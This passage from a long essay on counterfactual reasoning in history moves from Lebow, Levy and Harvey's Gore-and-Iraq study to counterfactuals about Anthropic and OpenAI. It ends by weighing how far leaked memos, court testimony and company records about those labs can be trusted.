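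Lebow is right that antecedents can come from anywhere as long as they are realistic. But the epidemiologists in his example have reliable equations for what happens after they choose the rate, so the example supports Levy's view of the path that follows the antecedent. Levy drops the demand for statistics here and accepts other evidence, including case studies and documents that record what leaders planned to do in various circumstances.

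Evidence of that kind has overturned at least one famous counterfactual. After the Cuban missile crisis, many American officials and scholars believed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had shown more resolve in earlier confrontations. According to Lebow, this belief influenced later policy, including the decision to intervene in Vietnam. Soviet evidence that emerged under Mikhail Gorbachev suggested that Khrushchev had in fact overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He expected an American invasion of Cuba, and he sent the missiles secretly because he feared the US navy would stop them. On that evidence, a tougher Kennedy would have given him more reason to send them.

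The example also supports Lebow's more general claim that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Historians rarely find direct proof of a motive, so they infer it from what a person said, wanted and did at other times. They use the same evidence to predict what that person would have done in slightly different circumstances.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Even a well-supported prediction becomes less reliable with each added step. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant story in which Mozart lives to 65 and no world war or Holocaust occurs. The story requires an older Mozart to develop a new style, other artists to adopt it, Romanticism to lose ground, and nationalism to weaken as a result. If a story has five such steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance. With eight steps, the chance is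 0.4%. Even if each of the eight steps had a 90% chance, the story would probably fail.

Any one detailed alternative is improbable, but there are so many alternatives that together they may have been quite likely, so this arithmetic doesn't show that the actual course of history was inevitable. Lebow therefore asks writers to say whether they are predicting one particular world or only a world different from ours. "Without the assassination, there would have been no war in August 1914" is much easier to defend than a counterfactual account of Europe in 1950.

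Fearon recommends limiting counterfactuals to causes and effects that lie close together in time and space. Lebow finds this too restrictive, because the most interesting counterfactuals are about small events with large and distant effects. Levy argues that historians may attempt longer causal chains if they admit how much less certain the result is.

A redirecting counterfactual is a later event or reaction that would have returned history to its original course after the imagined change. In February 1965, Vietcong fighters attacked an American base at Pleiku in South Vietnam, and the United States soon escalated the war. Without that attack, the Vietcong would probably have attacked another base, which could have led to the same escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another soon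 comes along. Levy adds that American officials who already wanted to escalate could have provoked an incident and blamed the other side.

Another trigger for war may arise by chance or because somebody wants one. The second possibility is easier to overlook, and it matters for the argument about 1914. Lebow argues that if the archduke had survived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plan for a quick offensive in the west. A defensive plan would have made Germany more cautious and war much less likely. Levy finds this forecast quite plausible, and for that reason thinks the peace would not have lasted. German leaders could have made the same forecast and would have had a strong motive to fight before it came true. Fear of Russia's growth was already one of their reasons for going to war in 1914.

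Sometimes a counterfactual history would take longer to return to the actual course of events. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that with better weather or different decisions, the Spanish Armada of 1588 could have landed an army, which would almost certainly have conquered England. But they expect that the English would have regained their independence fairly soon, because the next Spanish king was far less capable and already had too large an empire to hold together. Whether the Armada's defeat "changed history" therefore depends on the date chosen for comparing the actual and counterfactual worlds.

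### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

*President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War* (2012), by the Canadian political scientist Frank Harvey, applies these rules most fully. Harvey argues that supporters of the usual explanation for the war, which he calls "neoconism", had asserted it without testing it. According to that explanation, the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 because of President Bush and the neoconservatives around him, who favoured using American power to remove hostile governments.

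Harvey's test starts from a logical argument, which *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy* reproduces. He reasons that if neoconservative preferences in a Bush administration were necessary for the war, a Gore presidency would have been sufficient for peace. Supporters of the usual explanation are thus committed to a claim about Gore, though few of them had studied him. Harvey explained in Dalhousie University's *Gore of War?* (2009) that he decided to go back over the history and replace Bush with a Gore administration.

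The antecedent is a minimal rewrite, and Harvey worked mostly on what would have followed from it. Levy lists the subjects Harvey examined: Gore's beliefs and personality, the views of his likely advisers, the limits government organisations would have placed on him, public opinion, American intelligence failures, and how Gore would probably have dealt with allied leaders and with Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein.

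On several of these, a Gore administration would have resembled Bush's more than people assume. As a senator, Gore voted for the 1991 Gulf War when most Democrats voted against it. He was vice president when the United States bombed Iraq in 1998. His running mate, Joe Lieberman, strongly favoured removing Saddam. The intelligence agencies would presumably have given him the same mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons, and he would have faced the same frightened public after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

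Harvey concludes that path dependence and momentum explain the Iraq War better than neoconservative influence does. Path dependence means that early steps make later ones hard to reverse. A president who wanted weapons inspectors back in Iraq had to threaten force, and to make the threat believable he needed a vote in Congress and troops in the region. Bringing the troops home while Saddam was still obstructing the inspectors would have looked like a defeat. Each step seemed reasonable to many people who weren't neoconservatives. In October 2002, 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted to authorise force.

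In a reply to Lebow's review, Harvey (2012) notes that Lebow admitted scoffing at the book's argument until he read it. Bruce Gilley, another reviewer, thought the book drew attention back to the unrivalled power of the United States and the effects of the September 11 attacks. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies how leaders' beliefs affect military interventions, called the book's argument provocative in her introduction to a symposium on it.

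The most damaging objection is that Harvey's evidence about Democrats comes from Bush's presidency, which the counterfactual removes. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Democrats who responded to Bush's proposals on Iraq were in a different position from a Democratic president deciding whether to raise the subject. The votes and speeches of 2002 are therefore much better evidence of what Democrats would accept from Bush than of what Gore would have started. Momentum has the same weakness as an explanation, because it accounts for how a confrontation became a war but not for how the confrontation began.

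The post describes another way a different president could have avoided war. Leaders disagree about how to fight as well as whether to. A president who expected a quick operation might have invaded Iraq, while one who thought an invasion must be followed by years of rebuilding might have judged it too difficult. So Gore could have shared Bush's view of Saddam and still decided against an invasion.

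If Harvey is right about Gore, Bush's beliefs were not necessary for a war with Iraq. They may still have played a part in the war that happened, because Gore might have gone to war for different reasons.

Harvey's study is a good model even for people who reject its conclusion. He states the antecedent, leaves the rest of the history up to the election unchanged, and sets out the steps to war one by one, so critics can say which step they doubt. Harvey changed the president and concluded that little else would have changed, so counterfactual history doesn't always favour chance and great individuals, as is commonly thought.

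### Do experts pick the counterfactuals that suit them?

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union, dismissed them as "parlour games". Richard Evans, a historian of Germany, wrote in 2013 that "wishful thinking is everywhere in the world of historical counterfactual". Levy summarises the complaint as being that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and end up with the history or the politics they preferred at the start. Levy's own examples of careful work partly support the critics, since scholars who stress chance and scholars who stress deep causes have reached opposite conclusions about the same wars.

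Carr did not avoid counterfactuals himself. Lebow observes that when Carr wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Russian Revolution, he implied that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. This counterfactual was just as speculative as if Carr had stated it, and it was harder for readers to challenge.

Psychologists can test the charge of self-serving judgment. Philip Tetlock, who edited the 1996 collection with Belkin, did so in a 1998 article subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right". He asked professional observers of world politics about near misses, moments when history might easily have gone another way. Experts tended to deny that a near miss had been close when it threatened their preferred explanation of the past, but they welcomed near misses when their own forecasts had failed. For example, someone who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party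 would keep power could argue that the failed coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who liked simple explanations and definite answers.

Tetlock and Lebow continued this work in a joint 2001 study. Lebow's earlier account of their survey of international relations specialists describes a similar pattern. The specialists with the most faith in general theories were the most dismissive of realistic counterfactuals. They were also the most likely to argue that later events would have returned history to its course. This complicates the rules, because Levy recommends looking for exactly such events. The rule about redirecting counterfactuals is sound, but someone determined to believe that an outcome was inevitable can always claim that some later event would have brought it about anyway.

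Hindsight bias affects even people with no theory to defend. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was always likely. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Historians are especially exposed to this error because they always know the outcome.

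Imagining other outcomes in detail can counteract hindsight bias, but it can also make people overestimate how likely those outcomes were. Lebow cites an experiment in which people read invented accounts of what might have happened to patients after therapy. They judged those outcomes more likely than people who hadn't read the accounts did, even after the researchers told them the accounts were hypothetical.

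Tetlock and Lebow found something similar among foreign policy experts. They asked when a peaceful end to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent end had become impossible. The two questions have the same answer, yet the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent alternatives. The effect grew when the researchers divided those alternatives into types, for example by whether the fighting spread and whether it involved nuclear weapons.

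Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending an 80% chance and a violent one 20%. When asked separately about four types of violent ending that cover all the possibilities, the same expert gives them 12%, 10%, 8% and 5%. These add up to 35%, which brings the total with the peaceful ending to 115%. Each estimate seems reasonable by itself, and the extra 15 percentage points come only from picturing the alternatives one at a time. A historian who spends a whole book describing one alternative is likely to overestimate its probability for the same reason.

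The experiments support Carr and Evans on how people misuse counterfactuals, but they don't support abandoning counterfactuals. An expert who insists that a crisis could only have ended peacefully is also making a counterfactual judgment, and Tetlock found that such judgments can be self-serving too. Experts who avoid imagining alternatives remain prone to hindsight bias, but imagining alternatives vividly leads experts to overrate them. Trying to be objective isn't enough to correct either bias.

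Anyone who estimates the chance of an alternative should also estimate the chance of what actually happened, and check that the figures add up to 100%. It also helps to reverse the politics of the case. A historian who thinks a narrowly defeated leader would have kept the peace can ask whether the same evidence would be convincing if that leader belonged to the other party. Levy thinks impossible counterfactuals are useful here because they can expose a double standard, even though they can't explain an event.

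Tetlock and Belkin's demand for testable generalisations also helps. Without it, they warn, counterfactuals leave us "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making". Levy would add process tracing, and comparison with real cases if any are similar enough. He also says writers are inconsistent when they claim that history depended on an accident and then describe with great confidence what would have followed. If one accident could change everything before 1914, later accidents could have changed everything too.

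Levy's main safeguard is to judge every counterfactual against a rival one by the same rules. To choose between Lebow's prediction of peace in 1917 and his own prediction of war, he would first ask whether the other conditions that helped bring Germany to war in 1914 would have lasted, or returned, over the next two or three years. Historians can look for answers in the war plans, army budgets and alliances of the time, which would have existed even if the archduke's driver had not taken the wrong turn.

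## Which counterfactuals about an AI lab can be assessed?

Some choices at AI companies could have gone differently about as easily as the wrong turn in Sarajevo, while other changes to their history would require the company itself to have been different. The table ranks four changes to the history of Anthropic and OpenAI by how much else would have to change. The last column gives a rough judgment of how far ahead a careful forecast could go.

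| Imagined change | Smallest rewrite that would produce it | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude in August 2022 | A few executives reverse one decision | About three months |
| Dario Amodei agrees to lead OpenAI in November 2023 | Amodei leaves or merges his own company, and OpenAI's staff accept him | About a week |
| Anthropic's founders stay at OpenAI in 2020 | Amodei and Sam Altman settle a long quarrel, and most of the group stays | About two years |
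| Anthropic exists but has no concern for safety | No small change would do it | None |

Changing more of history doesn't always shorten the period over which we can predict the consequences. OpenAI came close to collapse in November 2023, so a change as small as one phone call could have led to very different outcomes. Removing Anthropic from history is a larger change, but the company sold nothing to the public in its first two years, so the rest of the industry might have looked much the same without it until 2023.

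### One release decision

Anthropic trained a Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (Ellen, 2025), which is critical of the company, quotes its March 2023 explanation of this choice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To imagine Claude on sale in August 2022, we need to change only one decision about a model that already existed, but we also have to assume that a small research company had enough chips and engineers to run a public service, which is less certain.

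Google's leaders declared a "code red" after ChatGPT threatened their business. An equally popular Claude, released earlier, might have alarmed them three months sooner, but by December both histories contain a popular chatbot. ChatGPT's launch is a redirecting counterfactual here, because it would have started the race even if Claude had not. The ranking of the companies might not have returned to its original course. Anthropic could have become the household name, and nobody can trace the effects of that on money and recruitment very far.

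Whether a rival's reaction to an early release makes AI more dangerous can depend on what work the rival cuts. If OpenAI had responded by releasing its next model three months earlier, it would have had to spend less time on training, safety testing or product work. Less safety testing would clearly add risk, but less product work might not.

### The offer to Amodei

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and spent the weekend looking for a replacement. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to make him chief executive, and that he quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported that he declined the merger too.

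Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, described the merger talks under oath two years later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls a call that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement about a merger but also raised practical obstacles. He said the talks lasted "extremely briefly" and that he did not know what the obstacles were or which company had contacted the other. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Helen Toner, whom he remembered as the merger's strongest supporter on the board, publicly disputed his account.

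"Amodei accepts" could mean that he left Anthropic to run OpenAI or that the two companies merged. In the first case, Anthropic would have lost its chief executive but remained a competitor. A merger would have removed that competitor, and it requires changing much more of the history. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, that Amazon had just promised it up to $4 billion, and that OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft. The merger counterfactual assumes that these three competing investors would have agreed to share one company and that antitrust authorities would have allowed it.

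Amodei taking only the job is a smaller change, but it would still require changing his priorities, because he refused out of commitment to Anthropic. Capoccia and Kelemen's rule admits only options that lost narrowly, so it would probably exclude this one.

Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, did accept the job of interim chief executive that Sunday, but Altman was back five days after his dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes his return to protests by employees. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and the colleagues who followed him.

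If Amodei had agreed to run OpenAI, he would have had advantages that Shear lacked, since he had run research there and might have brought Anthropic's researchers with him. But he had left after a bitter dispute with Altman, and most of the staff were now loyal to Altman. Altman might have returned within the week anyway, or most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft and carried on with the same work there. If neither had happened, Amodei would still have been running a much weakened company. So although this counterfactual is easy to state and worth discussing, it can't support a claim about how safe OpenAI would be today.

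### The founders stay at OpenAI

The most natural way to imagine a world without Anthropic is to suppose that its founders stayed at OpenAI, which requires changing a quarrel that had built up over many months. Ellen quotes a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who writes that the founders believed Altman had manipulated them over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3, the language model that Amodei's team had built. Hao adds that Amodei wanted more control over the development of AI.

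Sutskever's deposition suggests how the quarrel might have ended differently. In a memo to the board, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, which were to run all of OpenAI's research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever thought the conditions unfair but admitted he didn't know them precisely. Amodei would have stayed at a very different OpenAI if Altman had accepted them, and would probably have left sooner if Altman had refused outright. The smallest change to history would be a compromise that both men could tolerate and that satisfied enough of the others to keep them from leaving without Amodei.

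A compromise might only have postponed the split. One member of the group told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the cost of training competitive models was rising and they would soon be unable to afford a company of their own. They had more time than they thought. Investors became far more generous after ChatGPT, and Musk was still able to start xAI in 2023 and Sutskever to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. So the same people might have founded something like Anthropic two or three years later.

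If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the main effects through the end of 2022 would have been inside OpenAI. It would have kept researchers who were very good at building larger models and who wanted to release them more slowly. They had already lost the argument over GPT-3's release, so they might have lost the argument over ChatGPT as well. Other companies had little reason to react to Anthropic before it had a public product, so we can forecast the effects up to that point with some confidence. The effects after 2022 depend on how OpenAI's internal arguments would have ended.

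### Anthropic without its safety concern

The motive counterfactual, which people most need for judging a lab's conduct, fits the minimal-rewrite rule worst.

Without their concern about safety, Anthropic's founders would have had less reason to leave OpenAI. Ellen says that prominent people in the AI safety community then recommended that engineers apply to the new company, and that billionaires who shared its aims provided its early funding. A company with no interest in safety would have lost many of those engineers and much of that money. Its internal debates would also have been different, because Anthropic hired people who were likely to object to a careless launch.

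Hao's remark about control suggests a more consistent version, in which the same group leaves OpenAI purely out of ambition. The group would still have needed hundreds of millions of dollars. Hao found that even Silicon Valley did not invest unreservedly in larger models until after ChatGPT. Some money was available earlier, however, and Inflection, a chatbot company, raised more than $200 million in the first half of 2022. Such a version of Anthropic is therefore possible. But it would have had different investors and employees, and perhaps a different product, so its differences from the real company could not be attributed to motive alone.

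We can partly remedy this by assessing the motive counterfactual one decision at a time. For the 2026 training schedule, we supposed that the same executives gave no weight to catastrophic risk. We can suppose the same for the handling of Claude in 2022 and the first safety policy in 2023, keeping the staff, money and rivals as they were at each date. Each change is small, and documents from the time may show what other reasons the executives had.

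Adding up the answers about individual decisions doesn't give the whole effect of the motive. If a written policy and a stubborn head of security would each have stopped a launch, removing either one alone would not have changed the outcome, yet a company without the motive might have had neither. Decisions also affect later decisions. If Anthropic had sold Claude in 2022, it would have reached 2023 with customers and revenue to protect. Some choices leave nothing to study because nobody at the company would have proposed the alternative.

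The biggest omission is that the concern helped to build the company, so it could have sped up the industry even if it slowed the company at every decision. Suppose it delayed each of three successive models by two months, but also attracted engineers without whom each model would have taken five months longer to build. A study of the three decisions would find six months of delay, but without the concern the third model would have arrived nine months later than it did.

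### Would others have taken Anthropic's place?

Most public argument about Anthropic's effect on the world concerns the existence counterfactual. An early version appears in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, a September 2023 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discuss it.

One commenter argued that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into a company indifferent to alignment. On this view, investors were going to spend the money on AI anyway, and Anthropic diverts part of it to alignment, very roughly 50% by the commenter's estimate. Another replied that probably no such company could have competed with OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success in building larger models. In that case, Amazon would have had no outside company to invest in.

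The commenters then disagreed about xAI and Inflection. One thought the two companies started only because Anthropic had intensified the race, and another thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The founding dates don't fully support either view. Inflection began in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before Anthropic had a product. Musk started xAI after ChatGPT came out, and he had his own quarrel with OpenAI. Both companies could probably have existed without Anthropic. But Microsoft hired away most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so founding a company was much easier than replacing Anthropic.

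The commenter who expected the two companies to start anyway was instead imagining that Anthropic existed but turned down Amazon's money. That is a decision counterfactual, and it leaves Anthropic's researchers, models and influence in place. People in the thread may have disagreed partly because they were imagining changes to different facts.

Ellen makes the fullest case that the founders did harm. He argues that they sped up AI by building GPT-2 and GPT-3, by publishing how performance improves with scale, and then by starting a company that competed with OpenAI. He guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. Hao's reporting supports part of this. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers at Google and Meta asked for resources to build large models, and their leaders largely declined until ChatGPT changed their minds.

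But most of that evidence concerns what the founders did at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. If they had stayed there, GPT-3 would still have appeared in June 2020. Hao's evidence also supports the other side of the argument about Anthropic. If ChatGPT persuaded Google, Meta and Chinese companies to invest heavily, they would probably have done so without Anthropic.

The claim that no comparable rival would have arisen has a cotenability problem. If Anthropic's founders were too talented to replace, OpenAI would have been stronger, and perhaps faster, had they stayed. To avoid this problem, a critic has to imagine that they stopped building large models altogether, which is a bigger change than imagining that they stayed.

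Anthropic's defenders have a similar problem when they say that others would have built equally capable models but would not have done its safety work. They have to explain why researchers are replaceable in one kind of work but not in the other. Their best answer is that profit attracts replacements for people who build products, but not for people who study dangers that customers don't notice. Ellen uses this reasoning against Anthropic. He thinks any company would have made its chatbot polite and inoffensive, because customers and governments demanded it, and he sees little else in Anthropic's safety work that could justify the speed-up.

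Anthropic's defenders can point to experiments with deliberately misaligned models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and cooperation with the British government's AI Security Institute. They doubt that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have done as much without a competitor that made safety a selling point. Some of this work might have happened anyway. The same researchers could have done it at OpenAI, if its leaders had let them, and governments were already asking for safety policies. Dubach adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic's practices as it competes more seriously for their revenue and contracts. This suggests that any positive influence Anthropic had on its rivals' safety practices was strongest in its early years, when it was small.

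Critics also argue that a race with fewer companies is safer. Going from three equal companies to two raises each one's chance of building the decisive system from one in three to one in two, so each has more reason to invest in making that system safe. An agreement to slow down is also simpler, because it has to satisfy one pair of companies instead of three pairs.

The benefit shrinks if other companies are racing too. Going from five equal companies to four raises each one's chance of winning only from 20% to 25%. If xAI or a Chinese company had taken Anthropic's place, there would have been no benefit. Removing a company can also strengthen those that remain, since its customers, staff and investors may move to them.

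Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a slowdown agreement, in addition to the number of companies. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Two companies making the same agreement could face the same lawsuit. Amodei is also one of the main advocates of slowing down together, so a critic who imagines a history without Anthropic needs to explain who would have pressed for an agreement instead.

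On this evidence, a race would probably have followed ChatGPT even without Anthropic, and Anthropic's place would probably have gone partly unfilled for at least a year or two. These conclusions don't establish whether the world would now be safer or more dangerous.

### Five likely steps

Both sides need several more steps to reach a conclusion about safety. A critic might argue as follows:

1. No equally strong company takes Anthropic's place.
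2. OpenAI and Google therefore feel less pressure.
3. They use the slack to release models later.
4. They or others spend the extra time on safety.
5. The extra safety work is worth more than what Anthropic would have contributed.

If each step in a counterfactual argument has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that the whole argument holds is 64% with two steps, 51% with three, 41% with four and 33% with five. The five-step argument is therefore about twice as likely to fail as to succeed. To give it an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

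Small disagreements about the steps also compound. If five steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. Two people who differ modestly about every step can therefore disagree about whether the whole sequence was likely.

A world without Anthropic might be safer for other reasons, such as OpenAI becoming more careful with Amodei's group inside it, so 33% is not the probability that such a world would be safer. The figure does not vindicate Anthropic either, because its defenders have to argue that another company would have filled the gap, that it would have cared less about safety, that its carelessness would have spread, and so on. At 80% a step, their argument is no more likely to hold. A claim that stops after one or two steps, such as "Google would have joined the race in 2023 anyway", can be much more secure.

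### A history without any safety labs

The risk researcher David Manheim imagines a far larger change, a "quiet" timeline in which nobody takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Language models first appear as a dull service from cloud companies, and around 2025 they begin to take over office work without much public excitement. Companies discover the value of much larger models years later than they did in reality, and by 2027 they have better chips for building them. Progress then accelerates sharply, and hardly anyone has prepared for the dangers.

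Some people blame the safety movement for speeding up AI, and seem to assume that without it the AI industry would have been slower and still worried about safety. Manheim replies that people would eventually have discovered the value of larger models anyway, with less warning and fewer people trying to make them safe. He says plainly that this counterfactual is a story and not evidence.

The story is not a minimal rewrite, because it removes several companies and changes opinions that many people formed separately. It also includes a change unrelated to safety. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, licenses its technology to other manufacturers after production problems and pressure from European regulators. The licensing makes chips more plentiful just when companies start to want them, which helps produce the sudden acceleration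 that the story is meant to illustrate.

A redirecting counterfactual could also bring the timeline without the early safety movement back towards the real one. Thinking machines were familiar from science fiction, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and many engineers were looking for uses for neural networks. On this view, AI might have been only six months to a year behind by 2025, with different companies in the lead and less interest in alignment.

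Manheim's general argument can still hold despite these objections, because it does not depend on every event in the story. It depends mainly on a hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving while nobody uses them for very large models, so progress is abrupt once somebody does. Ellen quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks in hindsight that this effect was real. He guesses that it outweighs the extra work the safety community could have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

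Ellen objects that the AI boom itself led Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to expand production. Without the boom, fewer and probably worse chips would have been available in 2027, and the late acceleration would have been gentler. How much gentler depends on the share of the improvement in chips that came from demand for AI rather than from games, phones and ordinary computing. Chipmakers' sales figures and investment plans from before 2022 could help to estimate that share, even though nobody can observe the timeline without the boom.

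## What internal records of AI labs exist, and who selected them?

To judge a counterfactual about a lab's decision, an outsider needs to know what the lab's executives knew, wanted and considered on a particular date. Some internal records of this are now public, but a litigant, a leaker, a reporter or the company itself chose each one for a purpose, not to provide a fair sample.

Researchers who use state archives have the same problem. Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, point out that people write down only some information, governments publish only some of it, and elites preserve only some of the papers, so the surviving records are probably not a random sample. Researchers usually respond by asking who wrote each document, when, for whom, what the writer risked by making a false statement, and who chose to release the document. The table lists the main public records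 as of early December 2026.

| How they became public | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who selected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Private notes and sworn testimony by executives | Emails with the Pentagon; some papers about pirated books | Opposing lawyers and judges |
| Leaks | Memos by Sutskever; over 200 pages of notes by Amodei | A 2025 message to staff about Gulf investors | Sources and reporters |
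| Critics' collections | The OpenAI Files | Essays by individual critics | The critics |
| Voluntary publication | Safety frameworks, test reports, incident accounts | The same kinds of document | The company |
| Legal requirements | A framework under Californian law; a yearly report on its mission | A framework under Californian law; a share prospectus | Officials set the topics and the company chooses the words |
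| Resignations | Essays and posts by former staff | Essays and posts by former staff | The people who left |

### Evidence from the courts

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI allowed his lawyers to demand private papers, including notes by its president, Greg Brockman, and to question executives under oath. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth.

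Lying under oath is a crime, so Murati had a strong reason to be truthful. But she was recalling an old conversation, and she now runs a competing company. A message OpenAI's lawyers wrote at the time would be better evidence of what they had cleared.

The trial also produced evidence that helps OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. He testified that the committee, which can stop a release, had formally requested delays twice and that its questions had delayed other models too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but adds that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

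A trial is less one-sided than a leak because each side can supply what the other left out. But lawyers ask only about matters that affect the case, and much of what they obtain stays private. For example, AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports that a judge gave Apple access to testimony and some related documents in its trade-secret suit against OpenAI. The public won't necessarily see that material.

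### The New Yorker's papers and the OpenAI Files

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The newsletter Tech Brew reported that the investigation drew on hundreds of pages of undisclosed internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI.

Sutskever wrote his memo on Altman to persuade directors who were considering whether to dismiss him, so it had little reason to include anything in Altman's favour. One memo begins with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", whose first item is "Lying". Sutskever later testified that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of the incidents with the other people involved. His memo and Murati's testimony therefore agree partly because Murati was a source for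 both.

Amodei's notes seem to have been more private. His remark that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself" is strong evidence of his opinion of Altman, but it does little to establish what Altman did.

The notes about OpenAI's charter are more useful. Amodei wanted a clause that would make OpenAI stop competing with, and start helping, any company that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely. According to the notes, this was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a company. The contract would show whether he was right about the veto.

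These notes also bear on the motive counterfactual. In 2019 Amodei had no safety-focused company of his own to promote, so the notes are better evidence that his concern was sincere than the essays he has published since Anthropic began selling Claude. They don't rule out that he also wanted more control over OpenAI.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei both left to found AI companies. That later rivalry can't explain what they wrote beforehand, but it might explain why somebody wanted the papers published. The reporters chose which passages to quote, and most readers will see only a few sentences of Amodei's 200 pages.

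Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warned social scientists about this kind of dependence on other people's selections. Accounts of the same period differ in their underlying theories as well as their facts, so a researcher who picks one account may also be picking a conclusion. One of his remedies is to rely on claims that historians of different schools accept. For OpenAI, those might be claims shared by Altman's critics and defenders, such as the date a committee reviewed a model.

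Collections made by critics need the same care. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled the OpenAI Files in 2025 to document concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture. Nolan (2025) reported in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the information had already appeared in the press. The collection is therefore a convenient index but adds few new sources.

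### When to trust a private note

Historians usually prefer a note made at the time to a later account by the same person. Hindsight can't distort the note because its writer doesn't yet know how events will turn out, and if the note is private, the writer has no audience to impress. If a planner writes in March that new chips won't arrive until June, the planner is probably not inventing an excuse for a delay that nobody has noticed yet.

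But people also use notes to try out ideas. An executive may write down a plan at night and reject it the next morning. The note proves that the executive considered the plan, but not that the company nearly adopted it.

Negotiators write to influence the other side, and they may exaggerate when they report back to their own side. In August 1941 Winston Churchill told his cabinet that President Roosevelt had said he would wage war on Germany without declaring it. The cabinet minutes are genuine, but Roosevelt had reason to encourage Churchill, who in turn had reason to encourage his ministers.

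Amodei's emails with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, raise a similar difficulty. They became public in mid-2026 through one of Anthropic's own lawsuits against the Department of Defense. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". Amodei's position was probably more than a bargaining move, because it stayed the same throughout the exchange and matched his public statements. A first demand alone would prove little, since negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get.

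Executives may also write with future lawsuits in mind. Stan reports that the antitrust complaint over an alleged pact to slow AI down is based on the companies' public statements. After such a case, a memo saying that a company chose a delay independently and purely for safety might be an honest record or preparation for a legal defence. The most candid authors may try to leave no record. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. As lawsuits multiply, documents from the labs' early years may prove franker than later ones.

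A later account is sometimes more accurate than one written closer to the events, especially if the earlier one was for the public. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Almost three years later, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

### What companies publish about themselves

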